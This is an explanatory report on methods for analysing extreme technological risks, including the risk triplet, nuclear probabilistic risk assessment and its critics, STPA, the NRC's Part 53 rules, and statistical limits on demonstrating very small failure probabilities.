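# Frameworks for analysing extreme technological risks: lessons from regulation and adversarial testing

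## What an analysis of extreme risk has to answer

An extreme risk is a possibility of harm so large or irreversible that trial and error is not an acceptable way to learn about it. Most safety rules came from trial and error. Cars and aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why, and regulators required seat belts and flight recorders. A society can learn this way only while it can absorb the accidents. It cannot wait for the release of an engineered pathogen to find out how likely a release was or, on a smaller scale, for a nuclear reactor near a city to melt down.

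People who have to judge extreme technological risks in advance can draw on two bodies of experience. Safety regulators in nuclear power, aviation and laboratory biology have spent decades estimating and limiting the risk of accidents that had not yet happened. Terrorism analysts have worked on intentional harm, as have red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These groups use different methods, and any method may fail on a technology it was not designed for.

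### Ordinary, catastrophic, existential and extreme

Ordinary risks, such as road accidents, have long records, and after each crash everyone else can learn from it. A risk is catastrophic because of its size. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports that definitions of a global catastrophic risk vary but tend to require a large loss of life worldwide. One proposed threshold is 10 per cent of the population, and most definitions include the Black Death. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, reserves the term existential risk for threats of humanity's premature extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The impact of a very large asteroid would be one example.

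A risk is extreme, as defined here, if learning about it by trial and error would be too dangerous. In a case study that accompanies Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a proposal to cool the planet by pumping sulphate aerosols into the high atmosphere. The long-term effects are poorly understood, and a country that started and then stopped might set off sudden, catastrophic warming. A full-scale trial would therefore commit the world to continuing the scheme. Every existential risk is extreme in this sense, but so are some risks that fall well short of a global catastrophe, such as a reactor accident that forces people out of a region for generations.

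### Risk as three questions

The definition of risk that engineers still learn comes from two American consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The analyst writes one line for every scenario, meaning a specified chain of events from a starting event to a harm. Line i holds the scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and its damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole list:

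R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Some invented figures for a chemical plant show why the list matters.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths | Probability × deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01101 |
| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00101 |
| Explosion | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Many engineers define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, and TU Delft's online textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives that version alongside Kaplan and Garrick's. On that definition the leak, the fire and the explosion are equally serious, and the plant's risk is 0.03 deaths a year. Few people living next door would consider the three equally serious. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives a risk curve,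 which keeps the separate probabilities and consequences that the average loses. For extreme risks, almost all the information of interest is at the end of the curve where the most people die.

They then allowed for doubt about the curve itself by replacing it with a family of curves. They used "frequency" for what somebody would count over many repetitions and "probability" for a degree of belief. John F. Kennedy was expressing a degree of belief when he later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", since he did not base the figure on a count of past crises. An analyst who is unsure how often the plant would explode can assign probabilities to the possible frequencies, and might end up 90 per cent confident that explosions come no more often than once in 20,000 years.

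A harder problem is the scenario nobody thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear plants, had questioned why anyone should trust a list of scenarios that is necessarily finite. Kaplan and Garrick answered that the alternatives to a reactor have unlisted scenarios too, and proposed adding a line to the table called "other". Nothing in that category has ever happened, so its probability can be estimated from those uneventful years using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. This is reasonable, but uneventful years mainly rule out high frequencies, and the damage figure, which may be the most important entry in the table for an extreme risk, has to be left blank because nobody has imagined the scenario.

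### Deep uncertainty and deliberate harm

Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, or cannot even list the outcomes. A casino or a motor insurer, by contrast, works with known odds. *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2024) lists several rough synonyms for deep uncertainty, including Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), unknown unknowns and black swans.

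Humanity's long survival helps us estimate the risk of extinction from natural threats, but we have no comparable record for man-made threats such as a pathogen that nobody has built yet. Humans have lasted about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Beckstead and Ord calculate that if natural threats had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping humans out each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 2 per cent, so the real risk per century is probably lower. This inference is somewhat weaker because anyone able to examine the record must belong to a species that survived, however unlikely that was.

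Analysts have long disagreed about whether to use probabilities at all in such a case. Kaplan and Garrick thought that thin data made probability the only tool left. *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk* (Aven, 2010) reports the opposite view from the policy scholar Andy Stirling, that risk assessment is irrational and unscientific without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes. The disagreement depends largely on a claim in Kaplan and Garrick's paper that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curves. If that held in practice, a number would only summarise the evidence. But where evidence is thin, experts start from different assumptions and reach different numbers, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell that this has happened. Aven defines risk in terms of events, consequences and uncertainties, and treats the modelled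 quantity separately. On that view, an analyst can report a serious risk without putting a figure on it.

Intent raises a different difficulty, because attackers can respond to safeguards. If engineers put a guard on a valve, an attacker who learns about it may target the pump next to it instead, though the guard does not make the pump more likely to fail by accident. The same research can create risks of both accident and attack. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, a disease that rarely kills mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even in animals immune to the original virus. Beckstead and Ord recount that two years later a group led by Mark Buller found a way to raise the rate to 100 per cent, along with therapies that protected the mice. An accident analyst would want to know how often such a virus might escape from the laboratory, while a security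 analyst would ask who could repeat the work on a human virus and what they would want from it.

### Six questions for any method

A method turns inputs into a result. Probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's technique, combines the probabilities of the steps in accident scenarios, and red teaming produces a list of weaknesses. An analyst can carry out either method flawlessly and still have picked the wrong one, used guesses as inputs, or handed the result to someone with no rule for acting on it. A framework adds the questions that an analysis has to answer whatever its method. The rest of this report uses six of them as tests.

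1. Which scenarios does the analysis cover? A full answer includes the harm at the end of each scenario, how the analysts searched, and what allowance they made for whatever they missed.
2. What supports the probabilities? A figure may rest on a count of past failures, on a model or on the judgement of a few experts. The reasoning that produced it may also be wrong.
3. Is anyone trying to cause the harm? If so, past frequencies are a poor guide, because the people behind them can change their plans.
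4. What level of risk is acceptable, and who must show it? Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its costs and benefits. Somebody still has to draw the line, and some rule has to settle who loses when the evidence is missing.
5. Who challenges the analysis? In 2009 about 20 leading AI researchers met to consider the long-term effects of their field and reported overall scepticism that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Beckstead and Ord objected that nobody who held the worry had been in the room, and that the panel gave no reasons for dismissing it.
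6. Does the method suit this technology? Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that leaving geoengineering unused is a feasible option, perhaps even the default. Other technologies bring quick profits, so a method that relies on someone being free to refuse may work for aerosols and fail elsewhere.

### Earlier general frameworks

The best-known attempt at a framework for every kind of risk comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which dates from a Swiss government initiative of 2003 (IRGC's *Annual Report 2017*, 2019). A team under the sociologist Ortwin Renn wrote the original version in 2005, and IRGC (2017) revised the summary. Analysts first frame the problem with the people it affects. They then appraise the risk by studying public concerns as well as physical facts, and judge it acceptable, tolerable with safeguards, or intolerable. Managers choose and carry out the response.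 The framework separates responsibility for understanding a risk from responsibility for deciding about it, so that each group can answer for its own work.

It also sorts risks by the state of knowledge about them. Car accidents are a simple risk. Failures that cascade through an electricity grid are complex because their causes are hard to trace. Releasing a new organism before anyone has fully assessed it is an uncertain risk. Genetically modified crops are ambiguous because people disagree about what would count as harm or benefit. The further a risk is from simple, the more people IRGC wants involved in judging it.

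This framework helps a good deal with acceptability and with matching the approach to the problem. It offers much less on attackers. The summary mentions terrorism among the sources of risk but focuses only on negative and unintended consequences. In *Global Risk Governance* (2008), Renn and Walker collected critical reviews and trial applications. Most of the trials concerned hazards that involve no attacker, such as listeria in soft cheese, acrylamide in food and nanotechnology. In one of the reviews, Ragnar Löfstedt and Marjolein van Asselt asked for a simpler framework.

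Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk ran a looser programme, and *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (Rhodes, 2024) collects its results. The chapters range from foresight, and a way of evaluating risks based on the idea of a social contract, to scientific reputation, with cold fusion as the case. The closing chapter, *From Evaluation to Action* (Sundaram, Maas and Beard, 2024), also works through a set of questions, seven in all. The programme put much of its effort into building a community of researchers able to study such risks, which bears more on who will challenge an analysis than on how to do its calculations.

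Gutfraind examined more than 90 strategies that engineers, military planners and others use against uncertainty, and identified 19 "pivotal properties" that a problem must have some of for each strategy to succeed. For example, barriers can be used when a hazard can be contained, early warning when it can be detected, and trial and error when a decision can be reversed. The list also includes facing an adversary whose aims and capabilities the defender knows, because the defender can then use game theory.

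The properties can be combined into a score. In its simplest form, each property a problem has removes a fixed share c of the remaining difficulty, so a problem with n of them has complexity (1 − c)ⁿ. By this measure, an asteroid on course for Earth is fairly tractable because it has five of the properties: humanity would have few objectives, survival first among them, few events are possible, few actions are possible, and astronomers can both detect the object and study it. If c is one half, those five properties leave about 3 per cent of the difficulty.

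Gutfraind calls the formula arbitrary, and the list rests on one person's qualitative judgement. Multiplying the properties also assumes that each one helps independently, although early warning is worth little to people who can neither contain the hazard nor avoid it. The scheme is more useful as a checklist. Extreme risks by definition rule out learning by trial and error, and often rule out reversal too, so entire types of strategy are unavailable from the start.

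### Whose values?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that anyone who chooses a definition and a method has already made contested value judgements. In a paper first posted in December 2021, they criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential account, a permanent failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. This puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same class as a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technical progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not group the two together. Later definitions refer to lost "potential" or "expected value" without defining those terms, so researchers can apply their own values without saying so.

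Cremer and Kemp's objection to method concerns expected value, which multiplies the worth of an outcome by its probability. Bostrom gives 10⁵⁴ future people a 1 per cent chance of existing, and on that assumption even a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction outweighs saving a billion people alive today. Cremer and Kemp argue that the calculation is least trustworthy in such cases, because nobody knows the probabilities and someone has to decide what a hypothetical life is worth.

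Defenders of the field can reply that the values matter less in practice than this suggests. Someone might want eight billion unmodified people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and give a future life 1 per cent of the weight of a present one. At 80 years a life, that future holds about 10 trillion people, who even at the reduced weight count for more than twelve times as much as everyone now alive. This person would put preventing extinction near the top of their priorities despite having no interest in a posthuman future. The reply works for extinction, at least for people willing to add up lives in this way, but not for technological stagnation, which the same person might welcome.

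Cremer and Kemp expect wide agreement that extinction is worth avoiding. They propose to study the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of what humanity should become, and to have deliberative assemblies of citizens consider recommendations about which risks to take. A definition of extreme risk based on whether people can safely learn by trial and error fits that separation, since it needs no theory of human potential. Analysts must still make some value judgements, because they have to decide what counts as harm before they can list scenarios. If they count only deaths as damage from geoengineering, for example, they will leave out the scenario in which everyone survives but one government sets the climate for all the others.

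## Building risk from accident scenarios: the nuclear example

American officials in the early 1970s wanted to know how likely a nuclear power plant was to melt down. No commercial plant of the kind they were licensing had done so, and about 200 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) could rule out only fairly high meltdown rates. The Atomic Energy Commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen proposed to break accidents down into chains of component failures and add up the probabilities of the chains. Failures of components such as pumps and valves are common enough to count.

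Some 60 people worked on the project over three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, published the result that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Engineers still use the same two kinds of diagram. For example, EDF Energy, a British operator, uses fault trees to estimate how often a plant's systems fail and event trees to estimate how often those failures would damage the core.

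### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive fragments in the fuel are still decaying. The heat falls quickly to a few per cent of its operating level and then declines slowly, but this is still enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it. Much of the analysis therefore examines how cooling could be lost.

An event tree traces accidents forward in time from one initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. The analyst lists the safety systems in the order the plant would need them, and the tree splits at each one into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Each path through the tree is a scenario, or one line in Kaplan and Garrick's table. The scenario's frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch on the path, given everything that has already gone wrong.

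The branch probabilities come from fault trees. The analyst starts with the failure of a system and works backwards through its possible causes until every cause is something with a known failure rate, such as a valve sticking or a technician leaving a switch in the wrong position. If any one of several causes is enough, the analyst connects them with an OR gate and adds their probabilities, which is very nearly correct for rare events. If all of them have to happen together, the analyst uses an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities.

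A hypothetical plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core. A pump will not run if its motor fails, which happens 6 times in 10,000 demands, or if its valve jams, which happens 4 times in 10,000. An OR gate combines these two causes, so each pump fails about once in 1,000 demands. The plant loses its backup cooling only if both pumps fail, so an AND gate combines the two failures. Multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 1,000 gives one in a million.

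The multiplication is legitimate only if the pumps fail independently. They may have come from the same factory with the same bad bearings, or stand in the same basement when it floods. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause disables several safeguards that the analyst had assumed to fail separately. Suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that also stops the other pump. The chance of losing both is then

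0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million. Each pump is exactly as reliable as before, but the pair is 51 times worse. Buying a third identical pump would barely help. If failures were independent, three pumps would all fail once in a billion demands. If the shared cause stops all three, the figure is still about 50 in a million. The owner would do better to install a pump of a different design in a different room.

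Suppose the plant loses outside electricity once every ten years and needs its backup pumps each time. Suppose also that the containment, a leaktight building around the reactor, would hold in nine core melts out of ten.

| What happens after the power cut | Yearly frequency if the pumps fail independently | Yearly frequency if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
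| Cooling fails, containment holds | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 220,000 |
| Cooling and containment both fail | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million |

A real analysis has thousands of such paths, and an error about one shared cause can affect many of them at once.

Duplicate parts can also change how people behave. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had two rubber seals. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they were counting on the second seal, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

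### The 1975 results and the Lewis review

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations, to work out who would be harmed. They calculated that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term, and that the chance of an accident quickly killing 1,000 people or more was 1 in 100 million per plant per year. For the 100 plants that the United States expected to have by about 1980, the combined chance was 1 in a million per year. The executive summary noted that a meteor had the same chance of killing 1,000 people in an American population centre.

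The comparison covered only deaths within about a year. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per year at any one reactor might cause 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. According to the NRC's own history of the project, some officials had hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing reactor accidents with other catastrophes, and the summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

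Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but were much more critical of how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Weak treatment of common-cause failures pushed the estimates down, while cautious regulatory assumptions and the failure to credit operators for improvising in an emergency pushed them up. They were certain, though, that the team's error bounds, given as a factor of five, were far too narrow.

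Lewis and colleagues were particularly scornful of how the team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to slide into the core and stop the chain reaction. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in 10¹² attempts, which the team took as the lower bound. For the upper bound, they assumed that all three failed in 1 per cent of the cases where one did, which gives one in a million. They then took the square root of the product of the two bounds and got one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 500 times higher.

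They preferred a later estimate by NRC staff, based on an actual failure. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had revealed that the emergency shutdown system did not work. From one failure in 659 reactor-years, with monthly tests to catch it, the staff calculated that the system would be unavailable about 6 times in 100,000 when needed. This was four to five times the figure in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

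The group also complained that Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 more without widening the uncertainty to match. Outsiders could hardly follow a calculation through the report, which had crippled peer review. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of expert judgement where data were missing, noting that racecourse odds are only opinions but match the results remarkably well over the long run. They worried, however, about judgements on events that nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core.

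In a television interview with The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis stressed that the group was accusing Rasmussen of understating the uncertainty, which is different from understating the risk. The two are hard to separate, because the average number of accidents to expect from a large fleet depends on the mean, which rises with the uncertainty even if the median stays the same. Rasmussen's team reported medians and described its uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be five times too low as five times too high. High errors raise the mean by more than low errors reduce it. With a factor-of-five uncertainty on either side, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. With the same median and a factor-of-50 uncertainty, it is about 17 times the median.

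The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the commission as also saying that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The industry disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work by the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, cites a milder view from an institute report, that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so.

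### Predictions against the record

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared predictions of this kind with the accidents that followed. Assessments of light-water reactors, the most common type, generally predicted core damage once in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the more pessimistic figure implied only about one accident. There had been three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, or five if each of the three damaged Fukushima reactors counts separately. The predicted number of large releases of radioactivity was 0.1. The actual number was two to four, since little radioactivity escaped at Three Mile Island and Fukushima can count as one release or three.

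Sornette and colleagues admit that such small numbers cannot support broad conclusions, and a rough calculation supports this. If accidents happen at random and the true average is 1 to 1.5 over the period, the chance of three or more is 8 to 19 per cent, so three would be only mildly surprising. Five would be much more surprising, but three of the five are the Fukushima meltdowns, which were not independent because one tsunami caused them all.

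If the expected number of large releases were 0.1 to 0.15, the chance of two or more would be at most about 1 per cent. But Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment, and nobody had calculated those figures for it. Without Chernobyl, Fukushima is the only large release, and the chance of at least one was roughly 10 to 14 per cent. The record therefore does not refute an average of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. It fits an average of one per 100,000 much less well, because light-water reactors alone have had two such accidents.

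To get round the shortage of disasters, Sornette and colleagues turned to smaller mishaps. They used a database of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009, compiled by the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool, each of which killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The losses follow a power law:

Pr(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ, with μ ≈ 0.7

Here C is a constant and the exponent μ measures how quickly large losses become rare. With μ at 0.7, a loss ten times larger is only about five times rarer, so the bigger accidents account for more of the total cost than the smaller ones. When μ is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, and one new catastrophe can cost more than all earlier accidents combined. The predicted frequency falls much faster as losses grow, and for events that cost more than $1 billion it was about a hundred times too low.

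The exponent hardly changed over time. After Chernobyl, incidents fell from 3.6 a year to slightly more than 2, but each one was as likely as before to become very large. Sornette and colleagues infer that the industry had become better at preventing accidents but no better at limiting their size.

Their cascade model is an attempt to explain the gap. An incident starts with some initial damage. With probability β it spreads to another stage, where the added damage is Λ times that of the stage before, and so on until it stops. If Λ is greater than 1, large losses follow a power law with exponent

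μ = |ln β| / ln Λ

Fitting the model to the predicted curve gives β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which imply an exponent of about 2.2. Fitting it to the recorded losses gives β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, and an exponent of about 0.5. The inputs differ by only about 5 per cent, but the difference compounds with each stage. An incident has a 0.5 per cent chance of spreading through 50 stages in the first case and a 7.7 per cent chance in the second, and by then each new stage adds about ten times as much damage in the second case as in the first. The model does not represent plant components such as pumps and valves, and its two parameters come from fitting the curves it is meant to explain. It therefore cannot identify what went wrong in the predictions, but it does show that small errors would be enough to produce the gap between predicted and recorded losses.

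The comparison of losses also has weaknesses. Sornette and colleagues say that the database is not reliable enough to base policy on, and it mixes different kinds of facility and generations of technology. Their predicted curve is also based on the *Reactor Safety Study*, which counted the cost of evacuation and contaminated land but left out damage to the plant and the price of replacement electricity. Sovacool counted property damage and lost production, so some of the gap comes from including different costs.

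Sornette and colleagues also report a more basic reply from practitioners, who have long used PRA to find weak points and discuss them with regulators, and do not expect it to give the true total risk. The early history supports this use. In one of the two reactors that Rasmussen's team studied, the largest contributor to core-melt risk was a problem with a check valve, which the owners of the affected reactors had dealt with by 1978. The team also ranked small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk, above the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. Six months later, a small leak and a misreading by the operators led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

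A risk assessment can rank accident scenarios correctly even when its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong. If every pump fails twice as often as the data suggest, the worst scenario is probably still the worst. But a correct ranking doesn't help anyone who compares the total with a safety goal, as regulators sometimes do, and leaving out a scenario makes the ranking wrong too.

### Scenarios nobody listed

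Rasmussen's team acknowledged that it could not prove its list complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed anything that would significantly change the overall risk. Part of the argument was that a large release could occur only if the fuel melted, and engineers understood what makes fuel melt. An analyst can therefore start from melting, which every serious accident must involve, and work backwards to its causes. This makes reactors easier to analyse than technologies that can cause harm in many unrelated ways.

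Lewis and colleagues accepted that no such tree can be mathematically complete, since a real plant has perhaps billions of possible paths. They asked instead whether the omissions could double the estimated risk, and they disagreed on the answer. Some members of the group reasoned that the missing scenarios might at most multiply the risk by a small factor, because several hundred reactor-years had revealed no important unlisted sequence, except possibly the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system this complex. The group as a whole was not convinced that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as Rasmussen's team had calculated. Fires fit badly into a tree whose branches allow only success or failure, because a fire can be small or large and people may put it out early or late.

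Some scenarios are missing from risk assessments because nobody imagined them, and others because analysts defined the study too narrowly. Sornette and colleagues list several exclusions of the second kind. Standard assessments treated one reactor at a time, as a closed system with a good safety culture, and ignored the pools that hold used fuel. They also covered only unintentional failures, which excluded sabotage. At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami struck several reactors on the same site at once. A tsunami reaching more than one reactor is easy to imagine, but a method that analyses each reactor separately cannot account for it.

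The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island. He argued that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, some combinations of small faults will always escape the designers, and that added safety devices make the system more complex. Leveson and colleagues agree that duplicate safeguards have limits but reject the claim that accidents are inevitable in whole industries. Perrow's classification put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues point out that complexity is partly a design choice. Engineers can often remove a hazard, which simplifies the system and eliminates every scenario that depended on that hazard, including those nobody had thought of.

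### Looking for unsafe control

Fault trees trace accidents to parts that break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks this is the wrong thing to look for, because a system can cause a disaster while every part works as its designers intended. *System safety engineering*, an online review of her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), describes her alternative, which treats safety as a property of the whole system. The analyst starts with constraints that the system must never violate. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, for example, one constraint was that methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, must never touch water. The analyst then asks who or what enforces each constraint, including managers and procedures as well as valves.

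System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) turns this into a method with two main steps. The analyst first looks for control actions that could put the system into a hazardous state. An action may be dangerous because somebody fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The analyst then works out how each unsafe action could come about, for instance through a misleading instrument or an instruction that never arrived.

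Three Mile Island shows the difference between a fault tree and STPA. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped through it. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators cut back the flow because an instrument led them to think the system had too much water. A fault tree for the pumps would have recorded a success. An analyst using STPA would have listed "operators reduce emergency cooling while the core is losing water" as an unsafe control action, then asked what the operators could see at that moment.

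Event trees can include human error, and modern PRAs include a good deal of it, but only errors that someone has already thought of. STPA gives analysts a systematic way to look for the others, which makes it most useful where PRA is weakest. The analysis can still be incomplete, because people have to draw the control structure and may leave something out. STPA also does not produce probabilities, so an engineer with a list of 200 unsafe control actions cannot tell from the list which to fix first, or whether the plant meets a numerical limit. The two methods serve different purposes, and someone assessing an extreme risk has reason to use STPA before assigning any numbers.

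### PRA in the new American reactor rules

For most of its history, the NRC required applicants to show that a reactor design met fixed rules and could withstand a set list of accidents under pessimistic assumptions. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the agency's attempts to write PRA into its licensing rules to the mid-2000s and notes that the older rules were still designed around light-water reactors. Developers now want to build reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal, for which many of those rules make little sense.

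The NRC published Part 53 of the federal nuclear regulations as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April 2026. Part 53 is optional, and applicants can still use the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, an applicant must carry out a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The results help determine which accidents the design must handle, which equipment matters most for safety, and whether there are enough layers of protection. The owner must update the analysis at least every five years until the plant permanently closes. The NRC does not rely on PRA alone; for a group of serious accidents, applicants must also show by conventional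 calculation that the plant reaches a safe state when only its officially safety-related equipment works. A companion rule, *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy the NRC but gives no number.

The proposed version of Part 53 would have required a PRA. According to the NRC's response to public comments (NRC, 2026), many commenters, including industry groups, called this requirement inflexible, especially for simple designs. Some pointed out that the NRC had approved a construction permit for Kairos Power's Hermes reactor without a strict PRA. The NRC then allowed the alternatives, though it conceded that some of them are still under development.

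The regulator refused to let applicants base their whole analysis on one worst-case accident, reasoning that nobody can set staffing, maintenance and equipment standards from a single event. It also kept the requirement to study a plant in every operating state. Analyses of large light-water reactors had shown that the risk can be higher when the plant is not at full power, and an analyst might easily have left out those scenarios as harmless.

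Like Lewis and colleagues, New York State's energy research authority complained that outsiders would struggle to check a PRA, in this case because applicants have to submit only a summary of it. The NRC replied that full submissions had proved impractical under Part 52, and that its own reviewers will examine the risk analysis more closely than they did under that rule.

The NRC has since proposed extending the approach. Power Magazine reports that planned revisions to Parts 50 and 52 would bring them closer to Part 53 and offer risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. As part of this effort, the NRC also wants fixed thresholds for deciding which events a reactor's basic design must withstand and which are rare enough to exclude. An error in an accident's estimated frequency could then put it in the wrong category.

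One commenter on Part 53 objected that new designs have too little operating experience for a PRA to be useful. The NRC answered that not knowing what can go wrong, or how often, would be a fundamental problem under any licensing system, and that designers and analysts have to allow for the uncertainty.

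## How far evidence can support a very small probability

In the early 1970s, American officials had evidence from about 200 reactor-years of operation without a meltdown. From this they could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that meltdowns happen less than about once in 67 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Confirming that estimate from experience alone would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, at least four times what the whole world had accumulated four decades later.

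Analysts who want to claim a smaller probability than the record supports have to argue for it, usually by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. When the claimed probability is very small, a mistake in the argument can easily be more likely than the accident.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If some value of p would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, an analyst who sees a clean record can reject that value with 95 per cent confidence. The boundary is where

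e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore support, at 95 per cent confidence, a claimed failure rate no lower than about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials cannot show that. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so claiming a failure rate of one in a million requires 4.61 million successful tests (Ashmore, 2014, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*). Humans have survived for 2,000 centuries, so the 95 per cent rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 670 per century on the natural risk of extinction, subject to the earlier caveat about survivors.

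The rule holds only if the trials resemble the use that follows. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes programs that stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. A buyer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see regular failures, even if all the other inputs match those in a failure-free record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. The rule also requires that every failure during the trials was noticed, including any hidden by other faults.

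Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit using Bayes' theorem. If an observer starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify only even odds of surviving the next thousand. An observer with prior knowledge can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that knowledge. In one of their examples, an observer finishes a thousand-hour test believing that a program has even odds of running for a million hours. That observer must have put the chance at 46 per cent before the test.

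The developer's reputation is not enough to support a very small probability of failure either. If all n of a company's earlier products met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product fails is still 1 in 12.

### Testing for one in a billion

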